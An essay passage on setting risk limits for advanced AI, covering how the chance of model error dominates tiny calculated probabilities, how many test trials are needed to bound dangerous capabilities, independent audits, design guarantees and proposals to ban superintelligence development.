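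The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. The JCSS advice is about hazards such as earthquakes, where much of the variation comes from nature and high reliability is prohibitively expensive. Its lower target also doesn't mean a smaller margin, as the example of the €20 million building showed. For extreme consequences, JCSS sets no target.

Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, which research can reduce. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, expect the uncertainty to persist as long as developers train models in ways that leave their inner workings obscure. If they are right, very low probabilities of failure may be unattainable for AI whatever limit is set, and the remaining choice is whether the benefits justify the risk.

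### When the risk estimate is wrong

A calculated probability is valid only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues write A for "the argument is sound" and X for "the catastrophe happens", so that

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is wrong, the overall chance is about one in a million. An error could also mean that the report overstates the risk, but when an estimate is this low, almost any other value would be higher.

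Serious errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss an American particle collider whose safety case put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even if each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a flaw. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that in advance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a similar disaster at a later collider, and notes that such an estimate is much more likely to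 be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

The same reasoning applies to AI limits. Suppose that a risk model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year. Model error then contributes 10⁻³ to the yearly risk, whatever the limit is. The last column shows the result if the chance of error is only 0.1 per cent. (Again, these numbers are illustrations.)

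| Modelled yearly risk | Total risk, 1% chance of model error | Total risk, 0.1% chance of model error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.099 × 10⁻³ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.000 × 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, lowering the modelled risk from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the total risk by only about 9 per cent. Lowering it further to 10⁻¹² removes another 0.1 per cent, so the choice between the two rules for extinction hardly affects the total. Halving the chance of model error, with the modelled risk still at 10⁻⁴, would reduce the total by 45 per cent. A stricter limit reduces the total by a larger share when the model is less likely to be wrong. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error, going from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ halves the total.

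With eight billion lives at stake, a 9 per cent reduction in risk prevents nearly 800,000 deaths a year on average, and as Köhler showed for gross errors, a constant extra risk doesn't change the best margin. But model error would still account for about eight million expected deaths a year, so effort spent on finding errors would probably achieve more than effort spent on lowering a calculated risk that is already very small.

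### What else could scale with severity?

Developers could stop further below a dangerous level of ability when the possible harm is worse. A wide gap gives some protection even if the tests are slightly wrong, and developers can set one without calculating a tiny probability. Raman and colleagues recommend acting when a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe. For models that anyone can download and modify, they suggest a limit halfway to the abilities of a human expert. The choice of halfway is a judgement, like Anthropic's abandoned buffer and the factor of 1.5 for hospitals.

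Tiers for worse harms could also require stronger evidence. When a model succeeds at a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, Anterola and colleagues put the true success rate between 3 and 56 per cent. By the same method, 10 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31 per cent. It takes about 300 attempts without a success to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. A rule could require the larger number for the worse harm. It would also have to specify how much computing power the model may use, because success rates keep rising as models get more.

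More attempts can't reveal a danger that the test doesn't measure, so the highest tiers would also need separate lines of argument. Ord and colleagues praise a safety report on the Large Hadron Collider that did this for black holes. The report argued that any small black holes would evaporate. It also argued that if they were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones and destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. In the AI example, the contribution from model error would fall from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. But if a tenth of the errors affected both arguments, for instance because both relied on the same mistaken test, it would fall only to about 10⁻⁴.

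Independent checking makes shared mistakes less likely, and rules could require more of it for worse harms, as Denmark's building rules do. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. To check a claim about restricted access, auditors would need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the safeguards and how well the company protects its model from theft. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body can enforce a common limit across companies, and that California's law penalises developers only for breaking their own rules.

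Some requirements don't need a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Aviation, for example, bans designs in which a single failure can cause a crash, and a similar rule for AI could forbid any design in which the failure of one safeguard leads to catastrophe. Firmer guarantees are difficult because developers can't inspect a model's reasoning the way engineers can inspect a hydraulic system. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI, at least for the most severe risks.

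For the most severe catastrophes, the rule could be not to build the system. JCSS accepts this possibility for structures whose failure would have extreme consequences, and Caputo and colleagues say that developers shouldn't deploy a system if safeguards can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a ban on development. It cites a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it.

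A ban avoids the need to distinguish a risk of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹², but it has large drawbacks. Under the proposed agreement, countries would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and the United States would give up its lead. The agreement would also create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though its drafters think that risk is smaller than on the current path. Inspectors would need a way to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished it. A ban that later collapsed could also leave the world worse off. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could lead to extremely fast progress once the agreement ended.
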